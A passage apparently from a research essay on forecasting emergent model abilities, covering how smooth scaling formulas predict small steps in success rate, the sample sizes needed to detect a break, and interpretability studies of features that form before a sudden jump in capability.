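
Testing intermediate sizes is informative because a smooth formula predicts how small the steps in success rate should be. Under the formula *p*(*N*) = exp(−*cN*⁻ᵃ) with *a* = 0.25, making a model 10% larger should raise its success rate from 0.1% to about 0.12%. A jump to 1% for the same increase in size would be a clear break from the curve, and about 1,100 attempts per model would detect it with 80% power. Sampling these attempts takes less compute than the training, since distinguishing a 30% chance of learning the task from a 70% chance takes about 21 training runs at each size.

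Wei accepts that testing models of close enough sizes might show any jump to be a continuous rise, but he argues that the smaller models' flat results would still give no warning of it. The small models' success rates are therefore important. If they are above the control's and rising, a forecaster can extend the trend. If 100,000 attempts produce no successes, the upper limit of 0.003% on the success rate still allows a smooth curve below it, so the forecaster should check whether the formula fitted to larger models predicts a rate above that limit.

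A forecast can also fail even when the curve is continuous, for example if a new mechanism that improves quickly overtakes an old one. Measurements inside the model might help in such cases. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually build internal features before they suddenly master a whole task. Researchers would need to know which features to look for before the ability appears, and they can't identify them from a jump in the score alone. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) notes that the same jump could come from one new computation or from several partial ones that only together complete the task.
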